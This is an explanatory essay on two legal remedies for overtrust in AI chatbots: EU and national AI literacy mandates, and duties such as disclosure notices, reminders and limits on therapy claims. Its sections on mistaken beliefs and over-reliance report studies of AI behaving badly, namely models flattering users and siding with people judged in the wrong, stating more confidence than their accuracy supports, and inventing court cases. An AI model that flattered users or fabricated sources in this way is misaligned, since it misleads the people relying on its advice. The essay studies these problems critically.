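# User literacy mandates and duties on how AI systems present themselves as remedies for overtrust

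## What overtrust is and where the two remedies act

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that an AI system is more reliable, impartial, caring or human than it is. Much of the current concern is about chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law, schoolwork and their relationships, and the answers tend to be equally fluent whether they are right or wrong.

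Lawmakers have tried two remedies. The first is the literacy mandate, a legal duty to see that people learn about the AI they use. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is an example. The mandate aims to give people AI literacy, which is the skills, knowledge and understanding they need to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks. The second is the self-presentation duty, which covers a system's statements about itself and how human it seems. It binds those who make or run the system. Article 50 of the same Act and many US state chatbot laws contain such duties. A self-presentation duty may require a disclosure, which is a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system. It may also restrict human-like cues, which are features such as a name, a claim of feeling or a warm tone that lead users to see a system as a person.

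### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can have one without the other. A clerk with a deadline may paste in an answer she only half believes, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still ignore it on the one subject he knows well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do.

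An experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, shows how far trust and reliance can diverge. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or did not. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. Participants who believed the adviser was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower. However, the label made no significant difference to how much the advice affected participants' belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. These are stated judgements and intentions, not actions, but they are closer to reliance than a trust score is.

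For the same reason, a questionnaire about trust is a poor test of any remedy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on a system when they should. That takes a comparison between what people did and whether the advice was right, and it gives three terms:

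- Over-reliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented.
- Under-reliance is rejecting the system's advice when it is right.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

In most of the experiments in the review, participants answer each question twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. Without the initial answer, a researcher cannot tell whether a person followed the AI or had already reached the same conclusion.

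All of this assumes a known correct answer, which questions like whether to leave a husband or change careers don't have. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reliance in such cases by its outcomes, for instance whether the user reached their goal and stayed well. Researchers would have to wait days or weeks for that evidence, and it is much harder to collect than a test score. Some of the mistaken beliefs described below do most of their damage in these cases, so the best-measured part of the problem may not be the most serious.

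### Four mistaken beliefs

**The belief that the system is human** takes two forms. In the plain form, the user thinks a person is typing. In the looser form, the user knows the system is software but still credits it with understanding and intentions. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) attribute this to conversational form. They argue that human-like language and expressions of empathy draw social responses from people and bypass their critical judgement, a pattern they trace back to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. Their argument rests on earlier research, not a new experiment. A disclosure that the system is software directly contradicts the plain form of the belief, but its effect on the looser form is less clear because that user already knows.

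**One form of overtrust is believing that a system is more accurate than it is.** The systems' output encourages this belief. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Readers also take an unhedged statement as a confident one. Users don't reliably rate more accurate systems higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared several versions of a chatbot, including one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On a benchmark in which the questioner pushes back, that version was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. People who used the two on everyday tasks rated the more accurate one as less trustworthy.

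Users can overtrust an AI system by mistaking its agreement for impartial judgment. Sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong, is common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

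Users have trouble recognizing sycophancy in a chatbot's reply. In Stanford's account of the same research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. Part of the reason is that the models rarely wrote that the user was right and preferred wording that sounded detached. One user had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a sharper effect in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants viewed agreeable chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. They seem to have judged a chatbot's fairness by whether it agreed with them.

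Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the Stanford research, says users generally know that chatbots flatter but don't notice how the flattery affects them. A course on sycophancy might therefore teach people what they already know.

**That it cares.** Gulati and Oliver write that users may believe a chatbot "knows" or "cares" when it is only generating statistically plausible text. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants described the advice as empathetic and said that it validated their feelings, often because they had no comparable support from other people. Others dismissed the chatbot as a "yes man". These remarks don't show how many users believe the chatbot cares, because a person can take comfort from a reply while knowing that nobody meant it. The belief matters most for companion chatbots,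 which their makers design to maintain a personal relationship with the user.

A user can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and correcting one does not correct the rest and could even strengthen another. Cheng and colleagues point to a common misconception that machines are more objective than people, and in their experiment sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. A notice that the adviser is a machine would therefore remove the belief that it is human but might, for some readers, strengthen the belief that it is impartial. Labelling the adviser as AI did not change the overall effect of the advice in their experiment, so there is no sign that the label had a large effect of this kind or that it protected anyone.

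### Why less over-reliance can mean worse results

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The user accepts some and rejects others. When she rejects an answer, she works it out alone and is right half the time. The table compares three ways she might behave.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct after rejecting | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
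| At the start: accepts 90% of right and 80% of wrong answers | 72 | 16 | 6 of 12 | 78 |
| General caution: accepts 70% and 60% | 56 | 12 | 16 of 32 | 72 |
| Better discrimination: accepts 90% and 40% | 72 | 8 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

General caution reduces over-reliance, from 16 wrong answers accepted to 12, but increases under-reliance, from 8 right answers rejected to 24. A regulator who measured only over-reliance would record a success, even though the user ends up with six fewer correct results than before.

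If *a* is the share of right answers she accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones, her total of correct results is 50 + 40*a* − 10*b*. Lowering *a* by ten percentage points loses her four correct results, and lowering *b* by ten points gains her one. Caution therefore raises her total only if it lowers her acceptance of wrong answers more than four times as much as her acceptance of right ones. That ratio depends on how good the system is, so a general warning does worse as systems improve. If only 50 of the 100 answers were right, the same general caution would leave her total unchanged, and if only 40 were right, it would gain her two.

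Comparing total errors is enough only if all errors are equally bad, and often they are not. The user used to make 22 errors, 16 taken from the system and 6 of her own. When she is cautious she makes 28, 12 taken from the system and 16 of her own. Caution therefore removes 4 of the system's errors and adds 10 of her own, so it is the better policy if an error taken from the system does more than two and a half times the damage of one of her own. That could be so where the system makes strange mistakes, such as inventing court cases, that she would never have made herself.

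The example also gives conflicting signs about whether the user trusts the system too much or too little. At the start she scores 78, and she would score 80 by accepting everything, which suggests that she trusts it too little. Yet perfect judgement about when to accept would score 90, and of the 12 results she loses, eight come from accepting wrong answers and four from rejecting right ones, which suggests that she trusts it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research and proposed a way to resolve it. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate that a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose. This separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following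 it on the wrong occasions, which can occur even when the overall rate is right.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran an experiment that looks much like the table. They gave 400 people logic questions from the US law school admission test and pictures of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. On the logic questions, people who saw unmodified advice that differed from their own answer took it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong, the same ten-point gap as in the example. When the researchers coloured the words of which the model was least certain, people took right advice 52% of the time and wrong advice 38%. The fall for wrong advice was statistically significant. The fall for right advice could have been chance, though general caution would also produce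 it. A plain reminder to verify the answer improved the balance between right and wrong advice accepted, with people taking right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44%. Nothing the researchers tried improved that balance on the jars.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. Bo and colleagues also showed good and bad logic advice equally often, which makes caution look more useful than it would with a more accurate system. If the system were right four times in five, rejecting good advice would reduce overall accuracy more. In the wider literature, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

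### From message to action

Training courses and on-screen notices are both messages, and researchers who study warnings have long held that a message must pass through several stages before it changes what people do. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) set out the stages for workplace warnings: attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor adapted the model to computer security and added stages that matter for training, such as remembering what was learned and recognising when it applies. For AI systems, the sequence has five steps.

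1. The user notices the message. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people never looked for the lock icon that marks a secure website. Habituation, the decline in attention to a warning that is seen again and again, does its damage here.
2. The user understands it, including what to do about it. A person may grasp that an answer could be wrong and have no idea how to check.
3. The user believes it, and believes that it applies to them.
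4. The user recalls it at the moment of decision.
5. The user acts on it. Checking takes time, and someone who has got through the other four steps may still decide that it is not worth the trouble.

Cranor warns against reading the sequence too strictly, since people skip steps and repeat them. But losses compound from step to step. If four in five users got through each step, only about a third would reach the end.

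A literacy mandate acts mainly on understanding and belief. Learners on a course are, at least in principle, paying attention, and there is time to explain why a fluent answer can be false. The weak point is recall, because a user may meet a doubtful answer months after the lesson and must recognise that the lesson applies. Cranor gives the example of people trained to detect fraudulent emails, who may spot messages like the ones in the course but miss the same trick when it arrives through another channel. Jurafsky's remark about flattery suggests a similar gap.

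A disclosure acts on noticing, and because it is on the screen during use, the user has to recall little or nothing. Cranor observes that a warning that appears when software detects a hazard also spares the user from working out when it applies. AI disclosures mostly lack this advantage. The notice that a user is talking to an AI system appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so the user still has to decide which ones to doubt. Unless the notice prompts her to check, it can at most make her more cautious in general, which is the second row of the table.

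Restricting human-like cues, by contrast, does not depend on users noticing or remembering a message. If a chatbot never claims to have missed the user, the user has one less reason to think that it cares. Cranor reports that warning specialists advise designers to remove a hazard where they can and warn about it only as a last resort. Experiments are needed to test whether a plainer manner does remove the hazard of overtrust.

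The remedies also place the burden on different people. Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it professionally. Under a literacy mandate, organisations pay for the teaching, but users have to remember it and judge each answer on their own. A disclosure costs the provider or deployer very little and also leaves the checking to the user. Restrictions on human-like cues put most of the work on the provider, who has to change how the model writes or how the product looks and may lose customers who liked it as it was.

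## The case for literacy mandates

Supporters of literacy mandates argue that training helps users judge AI answers better, and that users keep these skills when they move to another system. They accept that users must still judge each answer themselves. The EU put this idea into law in Article 4 of the AI Act, which makes organisations responsible for the teaching. Legislators have since rewritten the article once, and the current version requires less than the original.

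### How Article 4 changed

The 2024 wording, which the law firm William Fry (2025) reproduces, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. This duty began to apply in February 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Because of the phrase "to their best extent", organisations had to try to reach a sufficient level of literacy but did not have to guarantee it.

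The European Commission, the EU's executive, never fixed that level. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), the Commission's guidance is that there would be no strict requirements, because what people need to know depends on the context. Staff who use only generative AI would still need training on risks such as hallucination, when a model produces plausible but false statements. In its published answers on Article 4, the Commission warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". Its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* lists more than 40 examples of courses, workshops and similar schemes.

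In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the direct duty as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The Commission and the member states would instead "encourage" organisations to train their people. The Commission argued that a single duty did not suit every kind of organisation and so failed to achieve its purpose, and that it burdened smaller firms in particular. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the Commission expected the literacy change to save businesses €222.75 million a year. This is more than half of the €429.5 million it hoped to save through all the amendments. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, and an estimate of administrative costs leaves out any mistakes that the training would have prevented.

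Telecommunications industry associations welcomed the proposal, while consumer groups, doctors' representatives, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed it. In their joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended keeping the duty and wrote that any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of organisations that develop and use AI.

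Governments disagreed about the literacy duty in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Germany complained that the duty had caused too much uncertainty among businesses and asked for practical guidelines and free online courses. Responding to the idea of encouragement, Slovenia said that supportive actions "should not substitute for clear and binding obligations". Estonia also objected to moving responsibility away from providers and deployers, and suggested that public bodies help them, especially small firms. Portugal feared that literacy standards would differ between countries.

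The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) restored the duty on organisations in a weaker form and added a duty on governments to support literacy in the general population. The full chamber adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote. After negotiations with the member states, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and Council put the present wording into the Act on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), notes that the new duty on organisations follows Parliament's wording almost exactly.

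| Version of Article 4 | Duty on providers and deployers | Duty on the Commission and member states |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, to their best extent | None in this article |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | None | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy, with no guaranteed level | Support literacy in the general population and help providers and deployers comply |
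| In force since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of literacy, with no guaranteed level | Help providers and deployers comply |

The difference between "ensure" and "support" matters most when training fails. Suppose an employer runs a serious course and half the staff learn little from it. Under the 2024 wording, someone could argue that the employer had to try again because the staff had not reached a sufficient level. Under the present article, organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", which makes that argument much harder. An employer who does nothing still breaches the duty. The think tank interface observes that the softer wording reduces organisations' legal exposure but leaves the meaning of AI literacy as vague in practice as before.

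### What organisations have to do

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and that make people aware of the opportunities and risks of AI and the harm it can cause. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text.

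This definition doesn't mention reliance. A clerk who can explain that chatbots invent facts has the awareness it describes, even if she still accepts wrong answers as often as before. An organisation can therefore comply with Article 4 without reducing over-reliance. Whether over-reliance falls depends on what the organisation teaches and how.

Organisations have wide freedom in how they meet the AI literacy duty. In *AI literacy*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says organisations should give their people a general understanding of AI, consider whether they are acting as provider or deployer, look at the risks of the particular system in its setting, and take account of new developments. They don't have to use a standard course, obtain outside certificates or appoint an AI officer. The duty applies to organisations of any size or sector, and it covers general-purpose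 chatbots as well as specialised systems.

The agency suggests that an organisation first work out who uses which systems and for what. A local authority might find that its planners use a chatbot to summarise objections, while its benefits team uses one to draft letters. Both teams need to know that a model can misstate a document. The planners also need to know that a summary may omit an objection, an error they can't find by reading the summary more carefully. The agency proposes staged content that would suit such an authority, starting with the basics for everyone, then covering the specific systems in use, and then training people for particular roles.

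The agency also recommends keeping records of what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. These records are evidence that training took place, but they show little about what participants can now do. To assess that, the agency advises organisations to evaluate whether their measures met their objectives. It adds that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if harm results, which gives employers a reason to care about more than attendance.

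### The link to human oversight

The Act relies on people to catch the errors of high-risk AI systems, and supporters of literacy mandates argue that those people need to know what to look for. This practical argument does not depend on any theory of how people learn. High-risk systems include AI used for certain decisions in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI built into some regulated products.

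Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Without some training, the power to override is of little use, because a recruiter who is allowed to reject a system's ranking of job applicants may not know when she should.

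Cuatrecasas reports that the 2026 amendments postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until they apply, Article 4 is the part of the Act that requires a company to address the AI literacy of the recruiter in this example.

However, the argument from oversight is not enough to justify a general mandate, because the law can require training only for overseers. A draft that the member states discussed in February 2026 took this approach. It only encouraged literacy in general and pointed to the separate, binding duties for high-risk systems. Slovakia welcomed that clarification. Slovenia thought it insufficient and argued in its comments to the Council of the EU that people who work with any AI system should know how such systems work and what their limits are.

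There is a good case for Slovenia's position, because harmful over-reliance also happens outside the high-risk category. The lawyers who filed a brief with six invented cases were using a language model for ordinary drafting. A law firm that uses one this way would not normally be deploying a high-risk system, and nobody would be formally assigned to oversee it, so the person who asks the question is also the only one who checks the answer.

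### Knowledge that moves with the user

A notice or a restriction on human-like cues applies to a single product, but a person can carry what she knows about AI from one chatbot to another. She may use one at work, another on her phone, and a third next year. If she understands that a language model can produce a fluent sentence without checking whether it is true, she can apply that to all three. Supporters can therefore claim that one lesson achieves what would otherwise take many separate product rules.

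The case for literacy mandates is strongest where regulators have little power. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and run it privately, with whatever personality and instructions they like. Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or covered by Article 50, so a disclosure duty can still apply to an open-source chatbot. But a user can delete the notice from her own copy, and an anonymous developer abroad may never hear from a regulator. The user keeps what she learned on a course in both cases. Estonia's comments similarly describe AI literacy as a "horizontal, long-term capability" that belongs in schools, public administration and lifelong learning.

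It is less certain how far knowledge of one system carries over to another. It helps only if the new system fails in similar ways and the user recognises the similarity. Cranor's example of people who learn to spot fraudulent emails but miss the same trick elsewhere gives reason to doubt that they will. Someone who has learned about false citations may not think of that lesson when a chatbot tells her that her sister is treating her unfairly, although in both cases the mistake is to take a plausible answer for a well-founded one.

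### Errors that no notice could foresee

A notice is written before the conversation starts and has to suit every conversation, so it cannot show which answers need checking. A user who knows her own field and something about how the system fails can choose better which answers to check. Suppose, for example, that a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Thirty of the answers cite a source, and these include 12 of the 20 errors because the model often invents references. A user who knows this looks up all 30 citations and finds one error for every two and a half checks. A user who knows only that the model can be wrong, and checks answers at random, finds on average one error for every five checks, which is twice the work per error.

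This kind of knowledge can help users tell right answers from wrong ones instead of making them more cautious about every answer. The user in the example has no new reason to distrust the 70 answers without citations, so she loses little of the benefit of the right ones. The need for such knowledge also explains why the Commission thought that reading the instructions might not be enough. The provider writes instructions for all its customers and cannot know which of its model's errors a planner or a pharmacist would find hardest to notice.

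The argument assumes that courses teach people where errors are most common, but Article 4 does not require this. A course on the history of AI, its ethics and the structure of the Act could satisfy the German agency's first stage without making anyone more likely to doubt a false reference. Only training experiments can establish whether real courses make people better at this.

### Respect for adults' choices

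Supporters can also appeal to autonomy. A rule against warm or personal language changes a chatbot for everyone, including people who know exactly what it is and like the way it talks. Some of the LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* valued a chatbot's validation because they got so little from other people. Literacy teaching gives such users reasons for caution but lets them keep using the chatbot and decide how much weight to give its replies.

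The culture and education committee used similar terms in its opinion on the 2026 amendments, included in the European Parliament's report. It wanted literacy measures for children and young people to support "critical thinking, digital autonomy, and informed decision-making". The committee was making a point about education, not arguing against rules on how chatbots behave, and it is consistent to support both.

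Autonomy is a weaker argument against restricting AI systems when people use them at work. An adult who asks a chatbot whether to repaint her kitchen bears the consequences of bad advice. When a benefits officer accepts a wrong answer about someone's entitlement, the consequences fall on the claimant, who chose neither the chatbot nor the officer. Article 4 directs organisations to consider the people on whom they will use their systems. The reason to train the officer is to protect the claimant, and if restricting the system would protect the claimant better, the officer's freedom to use it as she likes is a poor reason to reject the restriction.

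Even in private life, informing someone respects her choice only if the information is of some use to her when she chooses. Jurafsky observes that people know chatbots flatter but don't notice the effect on themselves. Such users have the facts and are still misled, so more information may do little to make the choice their own.

### People the duty does not reach

The argument from autonomy fits private users best, but Article 4 leaves most of them out. It covers staff and others who deal with AI systems on an organisation's behalf. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission takes this to include contractors, service providers and even clients, provided they come under the organisation's operational remit. An ordinary customer who uses a chatbot for her own purposes falls outside that remit, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a "personal non-professional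 activity". A company therefore has to support the AI literacy of its employees, but not that of its ordinary customers.

This is a serious gap in a remedy for overtrust. People use companion chatbots mainly in their private lives, so much of the harm from believing that a system cares is likely to occur where nobody has a duty to teach them. The duty also leaves out children, although the culture committee pointed out that they often encounter AI early, without enough awareness of its bias and mistakes. The definition in Article 3(56) includes "affected persons" among those who should have AI literacy, but Article 4 gives no organisation the task of teaching them.

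Parliament tried to close part of the gap by proposing a duty on governments to support literacy among the general population. The final article omits that duty and has the Commission and the member states support providers and deployers instead. The Act now addresses public literacy mostly in its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its binding articles. A recital of the 2024 Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, describes a role for the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, in promoting public awareness. The 2026 regulation mentions existing frameworks for teaching digital skills to citizens and AI literacy to schoolchildren, which governments "could take into account".

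One reply is that if knowledge carries over between systems, training at work should also protect employees at home, and perhaps their families. But this does nothing for pensioners or people without work, unless someone passes the lesson on. It also conflicts with the advice to fit training to the job. A course that prepares a planner to check summaries of objections is useful at work, but it has little to offer her when she asks a chatbot about her marriage.

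A better reply is that the workplace is a sensible place to start. Employees act on AI advice in ways that affect patients, tenants and applicants, who usually cannot check it themselves. Employers can also train their staff, while no one can oblige private adults to attend a course. On this view, Article 4 is a partial measure aimed at errors that affect third parties, and its critics are right only that it should not be mistaken for protection of the public.

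Governments can reach other people through schools. California's Assembly Bill 2876, a 2024 law, directs the state's curriculum commission to consider including AI literacy in the mathematics, science and history frameworks when it next revises them. Beijing's education authority went further and told primary and secondary schools to provide at least eight hours of AI lessons a year from autumn 2025. Both put the duty on public education instead of on companies, and Beijing's sets a minimum amount of teaching, which Article 4 does not. Neither reaches adults who have left school, and they make up most of the consumers whom Article 4 misses.

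### Lessons that go out of date

Models change quickly, so lessons about their typical errors go out of date. Checking for misshapen hands was a useful way to recognise AI-generated pictures for a while. Later image generators made far fewer such mistakes, which gave people who still relied on the rule a reason to trust fakes whose hands looked right.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a newer model gives only five wrong answers in 100, and only one of those five is among the 30 with citations. The trained user still looks up every citation, so she makes 30 checks to find one error and misses the other four. Someone who checked at random would find one error for every 20 checks, on average. The lesson used to double the value of her checks, but now it makes them less effective than random ones. She may also feel safer than she should because she is still checking diligently.

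Supporters can answer that, under the law, training is supposed to keep up. The Bundesnetzagentur calls AI literacy an ongoing process, recommends refresher training as systems and their uses change, and says organisations should take account of the latest developments. But the Act sets no interval for retraining, so an employer could go a long time between courses before anyone could clearly call its training outdated.

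Another answer is to teach lessons that last: that fluency is not evidence of truth, that agreement is not an independent opinion, and that important claims need a second source. These lessons will probably survive several generations of models. But they tend to produce general caution, which does more harm as systems improve, and they may not help people tell good answers from bad. More specific lessons do help with that but go out of date quickly, so mandates face a trade-off.

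Teaching people how to find out where a system currently fails would ease the trade-off. Staff could ask a new model questions they already know the answers to, note which kinds it gets wrong and share the results with colleagues. The method stays the same when the model changes, and the findings are specific to the work. Employers are much better placed to organise this than schools or public campaigns, because they know which system their staff use and can collect its mistakes over time.

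It would still take staff time at every major update. For a large bank that is a modest expense. A firm of six people may have no one to run the tests, and the burden on smaller firms was one of the Commission's reasons for trying to drop the duty in 2025.

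## The case for duties on how a system presents itself

A firm of six people cannot test every new model before its staff use it, but the company that made the model can. That company also decides what the system calls itself, how warmly it writes and what it remembers about each user. Supporters of self-presentation duties want the law to regulate those decisions, so that protection does not depend on what each user has learned.

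The least demanding duty now in force is a single disclosure at the start of an interaction. Some laws add reminders during use, mostly for companion chatbots. Others limit what a system may claim or do, regardless of what notices it displays.

### One disclosure

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. Providers of systems already on the market received extra time to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but not to meet this disclosure duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

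The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that one purpose of the notice is to avoid over-reliance. The notice has to state that the other party is artificial, but it need not mention how often the system is wrong. Any fall in over-reliance therefore depends on users concluding for themselves that AI systems make mistakes and that they should check what this one tells them.

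Providers can choose the form of the notice. The European Commission accepts a greeting in which the chatbot identifies itself as AI, a label near the text box, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It rejects the word "assistant" alone, a general banner about AI on the website, and a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. It also rejects "This system uses LLMs", because a user who has never heard of large language models would learn nothing from it. A notice is required only when people interact with the AI directly. A chatbot on a council's website needs one, but a council officer who drafts her own replies with an AI tool does not have to give one, although residents may read much the same text either way.

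After the greeting, the provider's system must still disclose its nature whenever a user asks or the conversation suggests that the user is confused. *Show your work* (2026), a commentary on the guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper, sums this up as a duty to answer honestly when someone asks the system whether it is a machine. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for.

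No notice is necessary where the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. The provider has to show that this exception applies. The European Commission would limit it to cases where an average member of the likely audience has "almost no doubt left". People may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, but a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not.

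In another of the Commission's examples, it can count as obvious that an employer's internal assistant is AI if staff are properly trained and know they are using AI, so literacy training can remove the need for a notice. This is reasonable if the concern is that staff will mistake the assistant for a human, which trained staff are unlikely to do. It makes less sense as protection against over-reliance, because staff who know they are using AI may still accept its wrong answers.

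The *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid anyone to use a chatbot in trade in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. A Maine business owes the notice only where there is a risk of deception, whereas an EU provider owes it unless there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI. Maine's law also binds the business that uses the chatbot, while Article 50(1) binds the provider.

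Suppose a bank buys a chatbot from a software company and gives it a robot icon and the name AccountBot. In Maine, the bank could argue that no reasonable consumer would mistake AccountBot for a person, and leave out the notice. In the EU, the software company would normally have to build one in, because customers may still think a person wrote the helpdesk's replies. If the bank had named the chatbot Sophie and added a photograph of a smiling woman, both laws would require a notice.

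Utah requires less than either in ordinary consumer dealings. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a law firm's survey on Wiley Connect, reports that a business there has to disclose its use of AI only after a consumer's "clear and unambiguous request". In higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations, such as health, legal or financial services, it must make a prominent disclosure whether or not anyone asks. Disclosure on request mostly helps people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI, because someone who is sure that a person is typing has no reason to ask.

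### Reminders during use

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Its section on notices, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues.

A New York State Senate bill would have required a stronger notice, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, which also said that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section omits this statement. Most people who install a companion app presumably know that it is software, so the enacted notice contradicts a belief that few of them hold. The omitted statement would have addressed the belief that the companion cares, but it would also have made companies state as fact something about machine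 feeling that some philosophers regard as an open question.

Even the weaker notice may help people who already know they are talking to an AI. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it like a human. He thinks a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. If he is right, the reminder works by interrupting users, not by telling them anything new, so its timing matters more than its wording.

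Reminders every three hours look weak by that standard. A user who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening sees New York's notice at the start of each conversation but never in the middle, when an interruption would presumably do the most good. Over a year she sees about 365 identical notices, which is close to ideal for habituation. Experiments can test whether such reminders change what people do.

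Other states have kept the three-hour interval for adults and shortened it for minors. Wiley Connect reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, and Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require hourly notices for minors. Under these laws, a 15-year-old who talked to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours would get three notices, and an adult would get one.

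For adults, California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, resembles Maine's law in requiring the operator to disclose only where the chatbot might mislead a reasonable person. For users it knows are minors, the operator must always disclose and must repeat the notice every three hours, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. California and Oregon also require reminders that tell young users to take a break. These might reduce a teenager's dependence on a companion, but the teenager could come back trusting its advice as much as before. Limiting California's stricter disclosure rule to known minors also weakens it, because a child who gives a false age may receive only the adult protections.

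The EU sets no fixed interval for reminders. The European Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases but thinks riskier ones will probably need periodic reminders. Its examples include AI companions, systems that interact with children or older people, and advice on health, law or money. It also asks providers to avoid habituation, which it calls "banner blindness", but leaves them to work out how frequent reminders can be before they cause it.

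### Limits on what a system may claim or do

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, forbids deployers from advertising an AI system, or representing it to the public, as a "qualified mental health professional" or as able to act as one. The ban covers what the company claims about its product. If the chatbot tells a user during a conversation that it is a trained therapist, lawyers could argue about whether the company has represented anything to the public.

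Nevada's AB 406 closes much of that gap. A provider may not knowingly program a chatbot to state or imply that it can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. California's AB 489 forbids chatbots to imply that they hold a health care licence, and Illinois bans AI therapy claims much as Tennessee does, according to Wiley Connect. These rules address the belief that a system is more accurate than it is, which a notice that the user is talking to AI does little to correct. A user can know that she is talking to software and still give its advice extra weight because the app describes it as a licensed counsellor.

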